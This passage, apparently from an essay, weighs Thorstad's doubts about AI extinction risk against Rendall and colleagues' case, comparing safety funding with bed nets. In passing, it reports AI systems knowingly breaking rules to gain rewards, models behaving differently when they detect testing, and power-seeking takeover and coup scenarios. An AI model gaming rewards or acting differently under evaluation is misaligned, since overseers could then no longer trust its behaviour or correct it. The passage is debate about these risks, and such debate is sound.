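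In the earlier example of a $10 million grant, safety work saves more people alive today than bed nets if the risk from AI is 2 per cent, and the two save the same number if the risk is about 0.3 per cent. Someone whom Thorstad persuades to lower their estimate from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent should therefore prefer bed nets if only existing people count. On the total view, with 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, the same change makes almost no difference to the ranking.

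But gaps in an argument do not make its conclusion improbable. Rendall and colleagues cite a survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also point to systems that have knowingly broken rules in pursuit of rewards. Thorstad's evidence includes a language model's refusal, when he asked, to give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster. This is weak support, because models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result. Given the stakes, Rendall and colleagues think it would be foolish to ignore the danger even if it probably isn't real.

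A 1 per cent chance of AI killing everyone would deserve serious attention. That supports the Center for AI Safety's position that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other large-scale risks, such as pandemics and nuclear war. It gives less support to an AI ban lasting decades, which people concerned only with those alive today would reject at that level of risk.

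Thorstad's doubts also apply only to the danger that AI will seek power for itself. A general could stage a coup by replacing his soldiers with obedient machines, and the more reliably they follow orders, the easier the coup becomes. Someone who accepts Thorstad's argument has less reason to fund research on AI takeovers, but just as much reason to worry about who controls AI.
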